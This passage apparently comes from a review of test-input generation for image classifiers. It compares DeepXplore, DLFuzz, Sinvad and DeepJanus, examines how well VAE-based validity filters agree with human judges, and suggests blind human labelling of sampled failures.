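Dola and colleagues added a term to DeepXplore's objective that favours images the VAE reconstructs well, and accepted only images above the cutoff. With 200 seeds for each of the eight classifiers, this version produced 332 valid failures in 11.9 hours, while the original produced 121 in 11.4 hours. Neuron coverage was at least as high with the new term, so a search can aim for high coverage without filling its results with invalid images. But the researchers used the same VAE to guide the search and to decide which results were valid, which favours the new version.

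Such filters can also be badly wrong. For DLFuzz's MNIST images, one filter accepted 37%, another accepted 85%, and people accepted every image on which they agreed with each other. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so a filter trained on them treats even faint noise as abnormal. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) similarly argues that generative models easily screen out small pixel changes that should count as valid.

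The results for DeepXplore's MNIST images were even worse. Of the 93 images on which people agreed, the stricter filter rejected 65 of the 75 readable ones and accepted all 18 unreadable ones. Almost blank images may be easy to reconstruct, which would explain some of these mistakes. Across all tools and datasets, the two filters agreed with people 78% of the time.

These filters don't check whether the label has changed, either. Both accepted every image that Sinvad produced for SVHN, although only 9% of the readable ones had kept their original label. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) is more favourable to testing that considers the training distribution. It says such testing finds more meaningful faults, which help considerably in repairing a network, but can't guarantee that the network is safe.

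Restricting the changes can work well if the tester knows which ones are harmless. DeepJanus redrew the outlines of MNIST digits and produced images that people could always read and that mostly kept their label. The same method worked badly on photographs of house numbers. Riccio and Tonella suggest limiting the total distance from the original image, which TensorFuzz can do.

Once the guided and unguided runs use the same filters and limits, a tester can mix random samples of their failures and ask people to label them without knowing which run each came from. If people confirm that 60 of 100 sampled failures from one run are real, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. The tester can then count seeds, class pairs or clusters among only the confirmed failures to see whether guidance finds failures that are both real and different.
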